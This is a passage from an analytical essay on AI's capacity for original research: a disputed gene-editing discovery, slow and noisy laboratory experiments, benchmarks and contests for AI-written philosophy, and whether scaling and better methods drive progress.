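Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on any users' transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established evidence that the company used Mestre's work, and that Anthropic had acknowledged the enzyme itself was already known. Outsiders can't rule out a leak without seeing the training data.

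If there was no leak, the episode resembles First Proof, the challenge built on mathematical questions whose answers were known but unpublished. Claude would have taken 21 hours to reach a result that specialists had already found. That would be impressive, though the question wasn't open. But First Proof's organisers encrypted their proofs, while Mestre had typed his findings into the system that later reported them. The result is therefore weak evidence of what Claude can discover on its own.

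### Slow and noisy experiments

Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026), a Hungarian report, describes Anthropic's search for relatives of the protein that forms vaults, hollow barrel-shaped particles of unknown purpose found in animal cells. The researchers used Claude to search 15 billion proteins and found candidates in bacteria and viruses. They then put candidate genes into *E. coli* bacteria. Fifteen of the genes produced protein that the researchers could purify, and seven of those proteins formed vault-like particles.

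Edward Marcotte, a biochemist at the University of Texas, thought the real advance was the experimental confirmation, since earlier work had pointed to such proteins. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and now advises the project, said it was hard to tell how much credit belonged to Claude and how much to the company's money. Neither the search nor the experiments revealed what vaults do.

Experiments like these limit how fast an AI system can learn from its mistakes. Each agent in Chen and colleagues' study made about 30 attempts in two days, because a test took about half an hour. If each test were a six-week experiment on cells and each attempt depended on the last, 30 attempts would take about three and a half years, even with more agents.

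The outcomes are also noisy. To compare a treated group with an untreated one, a researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference needs roughly

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

subjects in each group, where $\delta$ is the size of the difference and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between subjects. (This uses the usual 5% limit on false alarms.) If the difference is half a standard deviation, each group needs about 64 subjects, and if it is a tenth, about 1,600. A Lean proof needs no such repetition.

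Experimental noise matters more when hypotheses are easy to generate, because noisy experiments can't reliably separate true hypotheses from false ones. If only one in 100 proposed hypotheses is true, experiments with those error rates would confirm about six false ones for every true one. Repeating the experiments that gave positive results would expose most of the false ones, but would require another round of laboratory work.

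Repeating an analysis does not reveal every mistake. Anthropic's *agents in biology* gives the example of an agent that retrieves coordinates from the wrong version of a genome, which can invalidate the biological conclusion. The analysis may still run without errors and produce the same wrong answer every time, whereas a Lean proof with a bad step fails to compile.

Physicists built CritPt, a 2025 benchmark, from 71 unpublished research-level physics problems whose final answers a program can mark. At its launch, the best model solved only about one in ten, even with coding tools. That score is a year old and is a poor guide to current systems, given how quickly scores on FrontierMath rose. But even if a model solved every CritPt problem, physicists would still need measurements to decide between theories of what dark matter is made of.

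### What automated laboratories change

Anthropic is studying whether AI can control laboratory robots with little human help, according to The Insider. Because robots can run many tests at once and work overnight, this would help most with questions that researchers can divide into many similar tests. In a typical scan of mutations, biologists already measure tens of thousands of variants in one experiment.

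The number of possible tests can grow faster than any laboratory's capacity to run them. *Собрать и объяснить* (2026), a Russian article, describes how a model proposed new versions of a small virus that infects bacteria. Researchers tested nearly 300, and 16 were viable. The virus's genome has 5,386 letters, so there are 16,158 ways to change one letter and about 130 million ways to change two. CAS, a chemical-information service, concludes that making and screening the designs now limit treatments based on such viruses more than computing does.

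Robots can't make cells grow faster. If an experiment takes six weeks and five are spent waiting for cells to grow, removing all the human handling saves at most one week. Michael Schnall-Levin, chief technology officer of the instrument maker 10x Genomics, predicts in Buntz's *10x Genomics CTO expects AI to leave some of biomedical R&D* that some biomedical research will stay "painfully slow" while other parts speed up enormously. His company now sells an agent that writes custom analyses of cell data, a job that often required a specialist programmer.

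*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that AI systems can't get good at most things without practice, and that the data they would need to practise most of those things doesn't exist. Automated laboratories could produce some of that data, at least in chemistry and cell biology, where a robot can repeat a test thousands of times. They would help much less with questions such as whether a drug taken in middle age prevents dementia, because researchers would still have to wait for the trial's participants to grow old.

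## Philosophical questions: what tests and published work show

Philosophers have argued about free will for more than two thousand years without reaching the broad agreement that follows a drug trial. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked about 1,800 philosophers for their views. About 59% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, the view that people can have free will even if earlier causes determine everything they do. About 19% believed in a kind of free will that determinism would rule out, and about 11% thought there was no free will. In ethics, roughly a third supported each of the three main families of theory.

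Opinion is too divided for anyone to write an answer key. If a test used the majority view as its key, a model could do well just by repeating that view, and one that found a good reason to reject compatibilism would lose marks. Researchers have instead tested whether models can recognise good arguments and write philosophy that experts take seriously.

### Rating critiques instead of conclusions

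The most careful test of whether models can recognise good arguments is the dataset that Cooper and colleagues built in 2025 for conceptual questions, which have no accessible answer and no agreed method. It contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts, called positions, on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind and AI safety. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Human raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 in several ways:

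- **Centrality:** how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false
- **Strength:** how far the critique refutes those claims
- **Correctness:** how much of what the critique says is true
- **Clarity:** whether a careful reader can work out what it means

The raters also noted padding and whether the critique kept to one issue. They then gave an overall score by multiplying centrality by strength and adjusting the result for things like insight and mistakes.

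Suppose a position claims that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would make Z true. Z then has a 75% chance of being true. A critique that completely refutes X has a strength of 1, but its centrality is only about 1/3, because it lowers the chance of Z from 75% to 50%, a drop of one third. A critique that says most philosophers reject a view, without explaining what is wrong with the view, has a strength of 0.

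One position in the dataset concerns the gap between "is" and "ought", the idea that purely factual premises can't establish a moral conclusion. It claims to bridge the gap like this:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows from two premises that look factual. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what somebody believes and could be true even if the belief were nonsense. Another critique is directed at the second premise, which makes a moral claim because it implies that we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks we ought to do. This critique scored between 0.95 and 1.

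Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique a score of 0.9. It noted that the first premise is descriptive, at least grammatically, but still claimed that the premise had hidden moral content. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion after little reasoning. Putting worked examples in the prompt could make models reason more thoroughly, which prevented some of these mistakes.

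A proof checker wouldn't have caught the problem with the argument about Aunt Dahlia, because the argument is valid and the dispute is over whether its second premise counts as factual. Pensatura, an AI philosophy system that Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are developing, faces the same difficulty. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay 2026) describes a working prototype that records each argument's premises, how they are meant to support the conclusion, and the objections to them. The prototype uses the proof checker Lean to check the arguments it has formalized. The lasting record of objections could be useful in its own right, and Lean should catch invalid steps, but philosophers who disagree about free will mostly disagree about the premises.

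### How well models judged the critiques

To score a model, Cooper and colleagues compare its overall ratings with a human's, one pair of critiques at a time. Let $r_i$ and $r_j$ be the human's ratings of two critiques of the same position, with $r_i > r_j$, and let $\hat r_i$ and $\hat r_j$ be the model's. The error for that pair is

$$\ell_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat r_i > \hat r_j \\ (r_i - r_j)/2 & \text{if } \hat r_i = \hat r_j \\ r_i - r_j & \text{if } \hat r_i < \hat r_j. \end{cases}$$

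Suppose a human rates three critiques 1.0, 0.4 and 0.0, and a model rates them 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5. The model correctly ranks the first critique above the other two, but it ranks the third above the second. The human rated the second 0.4 higher than the third, so that pair has an error of 0.4. The average over the three pairs is $0.4/3$, or about 0.13. The model's score is the average of these values over positions, and lower is better. Weighting errors by the gap between the human ratings makes sense because a model that reverses ratings of 0.45 and 0.43 may not have made a mistake.

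A judge that rates at random gets about half the pairs wrong and scores 0.173. Getting every pair wrong would therefore score about 0.346, which gives a rough sense of what the other scores mean:

| Judge | Error | Share of the worst possible error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 | 46% |
| Random ratings | 0.173 | 50% |

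The margins of error are around 0.02, so we can't distinguish GPT-5's score from Claude Opus 4.1's, or GPT-3.5 Turbo's from random guessing. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is much too large to be noise. Newer and larger models generally did better, although as far as we know, nobody trained them for this task.

Extra reasoning made little difference. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models, in which one model wrote out a long chain of working and the other didn't. The reasoning version did better in six pairs, worse in three and the same in one. If reasoning had no effect, the reasoning version would still win at least six of nine decided pairs about a quarter of the time. Their best guess is that developers mainly train models to reason on mathematics and code, and that this skill doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. That would fit the view that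 progress depends on automatic checks. But the two models with the lowest errors, GPT-5 and o3-pro, are both reasoning models, and the comparison doesn't include a version of either without reasoning.

Human experts still did better than the models. On a different measure, which averages the errors in the separate scores, Caspar Oesterheld's ratings differed from Emery Cooper's by 0.139 on the 209 critiques they had both rated, while GPT-5's differed by about 0.208. Cooper and colleagues concluded that the best models were beginning to approach expert performance. The newest models they tested came out in August 2025, and several generations have followed, so the dataset may no longer distinguish the best systems from the experts.

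### Whose judgement the scores measure

Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and most have no other rating, so a model's low error mostly means that it agrees with her. To find out how much that matters, four people rated the same 52 critiques, with two others rating some of them, and then spent seven or eight hours in meetings about their disagreements. They had agreed to change a rating only in response to an argument, not because they were outnumbered.

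Nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. In one case, raters who held opposite views about a critique's conclusion came to agree closely on how strong the critique was. This is good evidence for rating arguments rather than conclusions. Many of the original disagreements arose because raters had read a text differently, which discussion can fix.

A few disagreements remained. One was about a critique of the position that a lack of money doesn't reduce anyone's freedom, because only other people's interference can do that. According to the critique, it would be odd to say that somebody whose legs the government removed at birth is unfree to walk, but somebody born without legs is not. Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, and three others gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. They understood each other but disagreed about how compelling the comparison was.

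Raters sometimes have to take sides in a philosophical dispute too. In Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. About 39% of philosophers in the PhilPapers survey would take both boxes and about 31% would take one. If a critique rests entirely on the claim that you should take one, nobody can rate it without an opinion on Newcomb's problem. Cooper and colleagues found that cases like this caused much less trouble than differences of interpretation, but they had only six raters, who may share more assumptions than philosophers in general.

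Style is probably a bigger problem. Model-written critiques in this dataset are disproportionately weak, and the team's long ones are almost always strong, so a judge that recognised the team's prose could do fairly well without following any of the arguments. However, the team deliberately added critiques on which the best model judges disagreed, which makes the dataset harder for those models than ordinary arguments would be. Rewriting every critique in the same style and retesting the models would show how much they rely on the prose.

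### From imitation to original work

In an early experiment on longer answers, published in 2023, Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained GPT-3 further on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett to test how well it could imitate him. They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and to the model, then asked people to pick out Dennett's answer from a set of five. Experts on his work were right 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers had expected them to do much better. On two of the ten questions, more experts chose one of the model's answers than chose Dennett's.

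GPT-3 was weak by today's standards, and a good imitation of Dennett could reuse his favourite examples and turns of phrase without containing a good argument. The result is more troubling as evidence about the experts, since it suggests that even they can't always tell at a glance whether an answer came from somebody who had thought about the question.

Philosophers who used models for their own work were less impressed. Andre Ye and colleagues interviewed 21 professional philosophers for a 2024 paper and found that most didn't consider the models useful for thinking critically. The models of that time were good at summarising a debate, but the philosophers complained that a model had no stable beliefs, so it wouldn't hold a position under pressure, and that it lacked the initiative to raise a problem nobody had asked about.

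Opinions have changed since those interviews. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) reports on a study that followed 16 philosophers for three years and had them assess philosophical answers without knowing who or what had produced them. As the philosophers got used to AI, they increasingly recognised its formal competence but also drew sharper boundaries around what they regarded as genuinely philosophical thinking.

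The sixteen experts may have raised their standards so that AI would keep falling short, or experience may have taught them what competent-looking answers were missing. Both may be true, and the sample is too small to tell. Either way, the study suggests that expert ratings can mislead as a measure of progress, because the same person might give a 5 today to an essay they would have given a 7 in 2023. Researchers could correct for this by mixing some of the old essays in with the new ones.

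### An article written mostly by Claude

In 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy, knowingly published an article that Claude had mostly written. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, describes the process in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*. He supplied the thesis, narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, corrected some errors, edited some of the prose and approved the drafts. Claude did the rest, and Goldstein compares his role to that of a "heavy-handed supervisor" writing with a PhD student. The journal lists him as the only author and mentions Claude in the acknowledgments.

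Goldstein's role resembles Levent Alpöge's in the Riemann proof, but Lean could check whatever Alpöge didn't understand in that proof. Errors in Goldstein's article stayed in unless he or another reader noticed them. The finished article doesn't show how good it would have been if he had supplied a thesis and then left Claude to work alone.

The journal's editor in chief, Jason Brennan, described the publication as an experiment, so the decision to publish isn't a blind test of quality either. A paper can be interesting to publish partly because of who or what wrote it. Still, the article is decent evidence that Claude, working with an expert, can write philosophy at roughly the standard of a good journal.

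Later the same month, the journal banned AI-authored work. According to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*, the new policy says that journals both spread new knowledge and identify talented researchers. People have many other ways to share knowledge, but few other ways to show talent. This is a sensible reason for a ban, but it would apply equally if Claude's papers were excellent, so the ban is very weak evidence of how good Claude is at philosophy.

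### A contest for AI philosophy

Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell, of the National University of Singapore, have organised a competition for essays written mainly by AI systems, which may provide a better test. They aim to measure AI's philosophical abilities "in a way transparent to the philosophical community", according to Daily Nous' *Testing AI's Philosophical Writing with a Contest*. Entrants could give the AI systems some guidance and submit up to three essays on any philosophical topic, each with a report on how they had produced it. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the organisers expect to announce the results at the end of January 2027. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and Kenny Easwaran, and the first prize is $3,000.

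The reports on method should help separate the system's work from the entrant's, which is hard to do with an ordinary publication. Some entries may have involved very little human work. Weinberg (2026), in *A Request from an AI*, describes an email from an AI agent called Clips, which had generated an essay of about 2,300 words and was trying to enter it. The agent was having trouble with a rule that every entry needs a human custodian, who gives a real name and handles the correspondence. The email suggests that agents can manage much of the process around an essay, although we don't know how much a person had set up beforehand or whether the essay was any good.

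Brian Leiter, a philosopher who runs a widely read blog about the profession, was "pretty ambivalent" about the contest. In Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition*, he praises the judges but notes that they lean towards technical areas, where he thinks language models might do better. He suggests that the judges may find the essays poor, or may find AI's formal epistemology (the mathematical study of belief and evidence) as good as human work. His point about the judges is fair, because a prize for an essay on probability would be weak evidence about AI's ability to write on love or political authority.

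The contest will also reveal more about the best essays than about typical ones, since a good essay can win however many others fail. The judges know that AI wrote the essays, which may make them harsher or more generous than usual. Mixing in human essays and hiding who wrote each one would give a much clearer comparison, provided the judges couldn't recognise a model's prose.

### Whether an expert's authorship is evidence

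Hiding the authors assumes that only the text matters. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, and one of the researchers behind the Dennett experiment, disagrees. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* sets out his case for why journals should reject papers that AI wrote. It goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody has time to evaluate every argument fully, so readers need evidence about which ones deserve their attention.
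2. Human experts think better than language models, and their choice of words reflects things they are sensitive to without knowing it.
3. An expert who merely approves a model's text loses much of this, because nodding along is easier than finding the right words.
4. So the fact that an expert wrote something is evidence that it is worth thinking about, even if a model could have produced exactly the same text.

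Schwitzgebel's claim is about what to read and how far to trust it. He accepts that an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who makes it, and he doesn't oppose every use of AI in philosophy.

Dale Miller replied that publication in *Ethics* is such strong evidence of a paper's quality that the author hardly matters. Another reader objected that published papers vary a great deal, even in top journals. Some made-up numbers show how both could be right. Suppose 30% of experts' submissions and 5% of AI submissions are worth reading, and referees accept half of the good papers and 2% of the bad ones. Then about 91% of the experts' accepted papers would be worth reading, against 57% of AI's. If the referees accepted only 0.2% of the bad papers, the figures would be 99% and 93%. Authorship would still matter with stricter refereeing, but less.

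The second premise is the most likely to become outdated. Models may already think as well as experts about some technical questions, and Schwitzgebel's argument would no longer hold for those. He could still reply that a journal can't quickly tell which questions those are.

Matthew Braham asked whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, or a convincing solution to the problem of consciousness, would still be worth reading if an AI had found it. AI has since produced the proof, which clearly deserved attention, and mathematicians could confirm it with Lean within days. No comparable tool could check a theory of consciousness, so a busy reader would have to rely on clues such as the author's record. Schwitzgebel's argument is therefore strongest for questions where no other check exists.

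One reader of Claude's drafts said that when a passage by a human philosopher was hard to follow, they had always assumed it made sense and was worth the effort. They did not have that confidence in Claude's hard passages. An argument about consciousness is useless until somebody has followed it, whereas mathematicians can use a theorem that nobody understands.

A ban on AI-written papers would also be hard to enforce. Eli Alshanetsky worries that without a public way to verify authorship, editors would have to rely on pledges and their own impressions, and might favour people they already trust. Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) gives Maximilian Noichl's estimate that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance. Noichl notes that the figure depends on the detection software and how many false alarms it allows.

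The effect of false alarms can be large. If a detector flags a share $q$ of all papers, catches a share $d$ of those with AI text and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, then the true share is

$$\frac{q - f}{d - f}.$$

With $q = 15\%$ and $d = 90\%$, the true share would be about 16% if the false-alarm rate were 1%, and about 12% if it were 5%. An estimate like Noichl's can be useful for the whole field even when the software is too unreliable to support an accusation against any particular author.

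Some philosophers have proposed that journals accept AI work if a human author sponsors it and takes responsibility for it. That would limit the number of submissions and restore part of the evidence that Schwitzgebel wants, since sponsors would risk their reputations. It wouldn't address his worry that people approve a model's sentences too easily.

### Publishing a paper and settling a question

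David Strohmaier, who works on both AI and philosophy at Cambridge, expects AI systems to drive a significant part of philosophical research. In *AI for Philosophy* (2026), he predicts that this will make the subject "capital-intensive", so that progress depends more on money. He also says journals already receive many AI-generated papers of dubious quality. If the papers improve, philosophers could soon have far more good ones than they can read. But a paper only needs to add something to a debate, and very few have ended one. Philosophers have published thousands of good papers on free will, and the survey still found them divided.

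The philosopher Dan Kaufman, quoted at length in Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, argues that people who want AI to accumulate philosophical truths misunderstand the subject, whose point was never to end debates. His reasons are that credible disagreement has lasted for millennia on every significant question and that theories keep coming back after their supposed refutation. He sees philosophy as closer to literature than to science, and so thinks it matters whose voice a work expresses. He also doubts that software without feelings or perceptions can help anyone understand beauty or obligation.

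One reader pointed out that Kaufman's history omits questions that have since left philosophy, like whether matter consists of atoms. The reader also suggested that ethics has made permanent progress, for instance by rejecting slavery. Another reader answered that a moral consensus can always be reversed. That's true, but it doesn't make the consensus wrong, and a reversal could be a mistake. Galen Strawson liked Kaufman's piece but didn't think it was a virtue that philosophers keep reviving old theories, and he attributed some of it to fashion.

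A. B. Jimenez-Cordero made what seems the most useful reply, which is that even if philosophers never agree on a theory, they learn which arguments fail and why. Behaviourism, for example, identifies pain with a tendency to behave in certain ways. Hilary Putnam imagined "super-spartans", who feel pain but have trained themselves never to show it, and behaviourists have had to answer that objection ever since. Jimenez-Cordero thinks much of this work consists of testing each version of a theory against one objection after another, and that AI could become superhuman at it because the main obstacle is the number of combinations.

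The evidence so far gives this some support. By 2025, models could often tell a good critique from a bad one, which is a large part of what such a search requires. But they also made mistakes like the one about Aunt Dahlia, so a search through a million objections would turn up many bad ones that the model had rated as good. Somebody would have to sort through them, as with the imperfect checkers in other fields.

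Laas discusses a more ambitious plan by Louis Vervoort in *filosoofia automatiseerimisest*, an Estonian radio commentary. Vervoort wants to map existing solutions to connected problems and then look for one theory that solves as many of those problems as possible. A theory of causation, for example, should fit both science and our sense that people are responsible for what they freely choose. Vervoort thinks language models already do the mapping very well and will take over more and more of the theory-building.

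Oliver Laas isn't sure that a model could go beyond what its training data imply, such as by founding a new school of philosophy. He also argues that the source of an answer can matter. If Epicurus says that pleasure is the meaning of life, he is reporting what he learned from living as a mortal like us, which gives us some hope that his advice will work. ChatGPT's statement of the same view has no such experience behind it. This is a good reason to prefer Epicurus on how to live, but it hardly applies to a question like whether determinism is compatible with free will, where both would have to give an argument.

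It is therefore hard to say how far AI is from answering philosophical questions. The gap between AI and human philosophers has shrunk a great deal since 2023, and may now be small for a short paper written with an expert's guidance. But people haven't answered these questions either, and nobody knows how far they are from doing so. AI could match the best living philosophers in every respect while the survey's figures on free will stayed at 59%, 19% and 11%.

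Those figures might also change. If 90% of philosophers became compatibilists after reading an argument by an AI system, the system might have settled the question, but a very persuasive bad argument or a change of fashion could have the same effect. We would learn more from the 10% who held out, and whether they could still find an objection that the other 90% took seriously.

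## Whether scale alone closes the gap

Developers can't automatically reward models for good arguments about free will, but models might get better at making them anyway. As developers made language models larger and gave them more text, the models picked up many skills that nobody had specifically trained them for. If that continues, AI companies might get models to answer hard philosophical questions just by building bigger data centres. Whether this works depends on what has to get bigger, and on how much past progress came from size.

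### What people mean by scale

A developer can increase a model's size, which is its number of parameters (adjustable weights), or the amount of training data, usually counted in tokens. These two numbers determine the training compute for pretraining. With $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens, pretraining takes about

$$C = 6ND$$

arithmetic operations. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of data therefore needs about $5.9 \times 10^{23}$.

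A developer can also spend more on reinforcement learning, or on inference compute, which allows longer work on a problem, repeated attempts and many agents at once. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) notes that companies can use inference compute either to serve customers or during training. Reinforcement learning uses it during training, because a model has to write answers before a program can reward them.

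People who argue about scale tend to make one of these claims:

1. Scale is necessary. AI systems won't answer most open questions without much more of it.
2. Scale is enough with present methods.
3. Scale is enough only if researchers also find new methods.

Someone who thinks scale is necessary can hold either of the other two views. Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* presents the case for present methods made by Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research. Sam Altman holds a similar view. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back* quotes him calling bets against scaling language models "quite misguided", though he conceded that the models seemed much worse than people at very long tasks that need good judgement.

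Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks researchers need new methods. In November 2025 he said another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference, but he doubted it would transform everything. His reason, quoted in TMTPOST's *Ilya Sutskever Says AI's 'Scaling Era' is Ending*, is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He still sees a role for scale. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him describing a return to the age of research, "just with big computers". Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* reports that in July 2026 Nvidia put $5 billion into his company and promised access to its Vera Rubin hardware.

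Supporters of scaling often cite the computer scientist Richard Sutton, whose "bitter lesson" is that general methods using a lot of computation usually beat attempts to build in human knowledge. But Sutton told Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models mostly imitate people, and that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake these models. His lesson supports the claim that scale is necessary much better than the claim that present methods are enough.

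### The scaling law

Much of the confidence in scale comes from formulas that predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls as a power of model size, data and compute. The exponent for data is 0.095, so ten times as much data reduces the loss to $10^{-0.095}$, or about 80%, of its previous value.

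Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, replaced this with a formula that combines size and data:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}.$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because no model can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the extra loss from a finite model and from finite data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the fit used more than 400 models. The estimates were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$.

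With $a = 0.34$, ten times as many parameters cut the size term to $10^{-0.34}$, or 46%, of its value. The effect on the total is much smaller, as these results from the formula show:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute relative to Chinchilla | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.9 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.94 |
| Ten times the parameters | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 10 | 1.89 |
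| Ten times the parameters and the data | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.81 |
| No limit on either | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | 1.69 |

Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla to test their formula against the earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size but was trained on more than four times as much data, and it performed better with about the same compute. Developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used. So even under the law that people cite for scaling, knowing how to divide compute between model size and data mattered, as well as having more compute.

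The choice of data matters too. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) fits the same kind of formula to individual benchmarks and compares ways of selecting documents. A developer who wants a better score can pick text that resembles the benchmark, but nobody knows what text resembles the answer to an open question.

### Lower loss and new abilities

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased successor, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The post uses log-perplexity, another name for this kind of loss. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. We take the probability the model gave to each correct token in a text it hasn't seen, then average the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities.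 If a model gave three correct tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, its log-perplexity would be $(0.105 + 0.693 + 2.303)/3$, or about 1.03.

On OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki says groundbreaking mathematics began to appear when the company upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. These losses correspond to typical probabilities (geometric means) of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. He also says nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

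Loss is a poor guide to particular abilities because it is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with a hard question. Suppose that one token in 10,000 introduces the key idea in a proof, and that a better model raises the probability of that token from one in a million to one in a hundred. The average loss falls by only

$$\frac{\ln(10{,}000)}{10{,}000} \approx 0.0009.$$

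The model could now find the idea in about a hundred attempts instead of a million, but this improvement would barely change the loss on OpenAI's graph. The loss could fall much more if the model got better at predicting names and punctuation.

A capable model can have a very high loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives that letter a probability of zero.

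*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) provides some evidence that a model's loss predicts its average error over a set of tests. Such predictions help a developer decide whether a larger model is worth building, but an average over questions with known answers doesn't indicate which open question a model will answer next.

OpenAI's models don't fit a sharp threshold at a loss of 0.76. The company credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, but thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* includes a statement from Microsoft that puts that model's base version near 0.82. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on the same text with the same tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens). If loss largely determines ability, MAI-2 should do about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on open problems after similar further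 training.

The newsletter also observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although GPT-5.2 was far better at mathematics. Writing out its working before answering can make a model much more capable, but OpenAI notes that this doesn't reduce the loss.

Part of that flat stretch may come from how OpenAI measured it, because the company changed its tokenizer in 2024. If GPT-4 divides a text into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.91, its total loss is 910. If a new tokenizer divides the same text into 900 longer tokens, a model that predicts the text equally well will average $910/900$, or 1.01, so a real improvement could look like no change. Ord worries that the shape of the graph is this kind of artefact, while the newsletter doubts it. Reporting loss per byte of text instead of per token would remove the problem.

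OpenAI plots the falling loss against the date, so even a clean graph wouldn't show how much of the fall came from scale. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, which leaves open how much each contributed.

### Progress from better methods

GPT-5 is the clearest case of a model that improved on GPT-4.5 with what was probably a smaller final training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says each earlier generation of GPT used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. GPT-5 broke the pattern because reasoning training had become a better investment than more pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that the new training methods could match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a company that would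 have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could get the same result by cutting pretraining to $20 million and keeping later training at $2 million.

Larger models were still improving as of GPT-4.5, which used about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* estimates the gains from extra pretraining using Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and came out within eight months of each other. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the trend across those models predicts. It was still a disappointment, because other companies had found cheaper ways to improve their models. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model.

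Compute also helped produce the new methods. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and the company's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion that year to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5's final training run may have been smaller than GPT-4.5's, but developing GPT-5 probably used more compute overall. A company with ten times the computing power can test many more ideas, so scale and new methods aren't fully separate explanations.

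Estimates of how fast methods improve vary a great deal. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the slow end, better methods make each unit of compute 1.8 times as effective each year, and at the fast end 5.3 times. The compute in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, methods would then account for between 27% and 51% of the growth in effective compute:

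$$\frac{\ln 1.8}{\ln 1.8 + \ln 5} \approx 27\%, \qquad \frac{\ln 5.3}{\ln 5.3 + \ln 5} \approx 51\%.$$

If the higher figure is right, a developer who froze today's methods and only added compute would progress about half as fast.

Estimates based on prices differ even more. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* cites price falls of between tenfold and a thousandfold a year, depending on the quality of the model. Competition probably explains some of the fall, since the price of models that anyone can download fell more slowly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) also found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen very fast, but that much of the progress in scores had come from using more expensive models.

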